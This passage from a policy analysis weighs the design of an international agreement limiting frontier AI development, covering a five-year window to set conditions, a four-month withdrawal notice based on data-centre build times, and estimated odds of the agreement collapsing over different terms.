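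Finke therefore recommends starting the limits immediately and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This sensibly avoids delaying the agreement over a question nobody can answer yet, but it gives a country that wants to leave a reason to block every proposal until the term runs out.

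The four-month notice period is based on how fast developers can build data centres. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, as might happen, the signatories would need to leave and respond within about four months. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

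Open withdrawal is much less dangerous than a breakout because the other country has four months to prepare. But a government could secretly get its staff and data centres ready before giving notice. A longer notice period would protect better against this, but it would also bind the signatories for longer if an outsider raced ahead.

The political risk builds up over the years even if the inspections work. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 12% over two years and 28% over five. In the earlier invented example, a person who put the danger of racing at 10% should accept a slowdown only if its chance of collapse was below 17%. That person could support the two-year agreement but not the five-year one. Somebody who thought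 a race was 99% likely to end in catastrophe should prefer even the ten-year agreement to racing.
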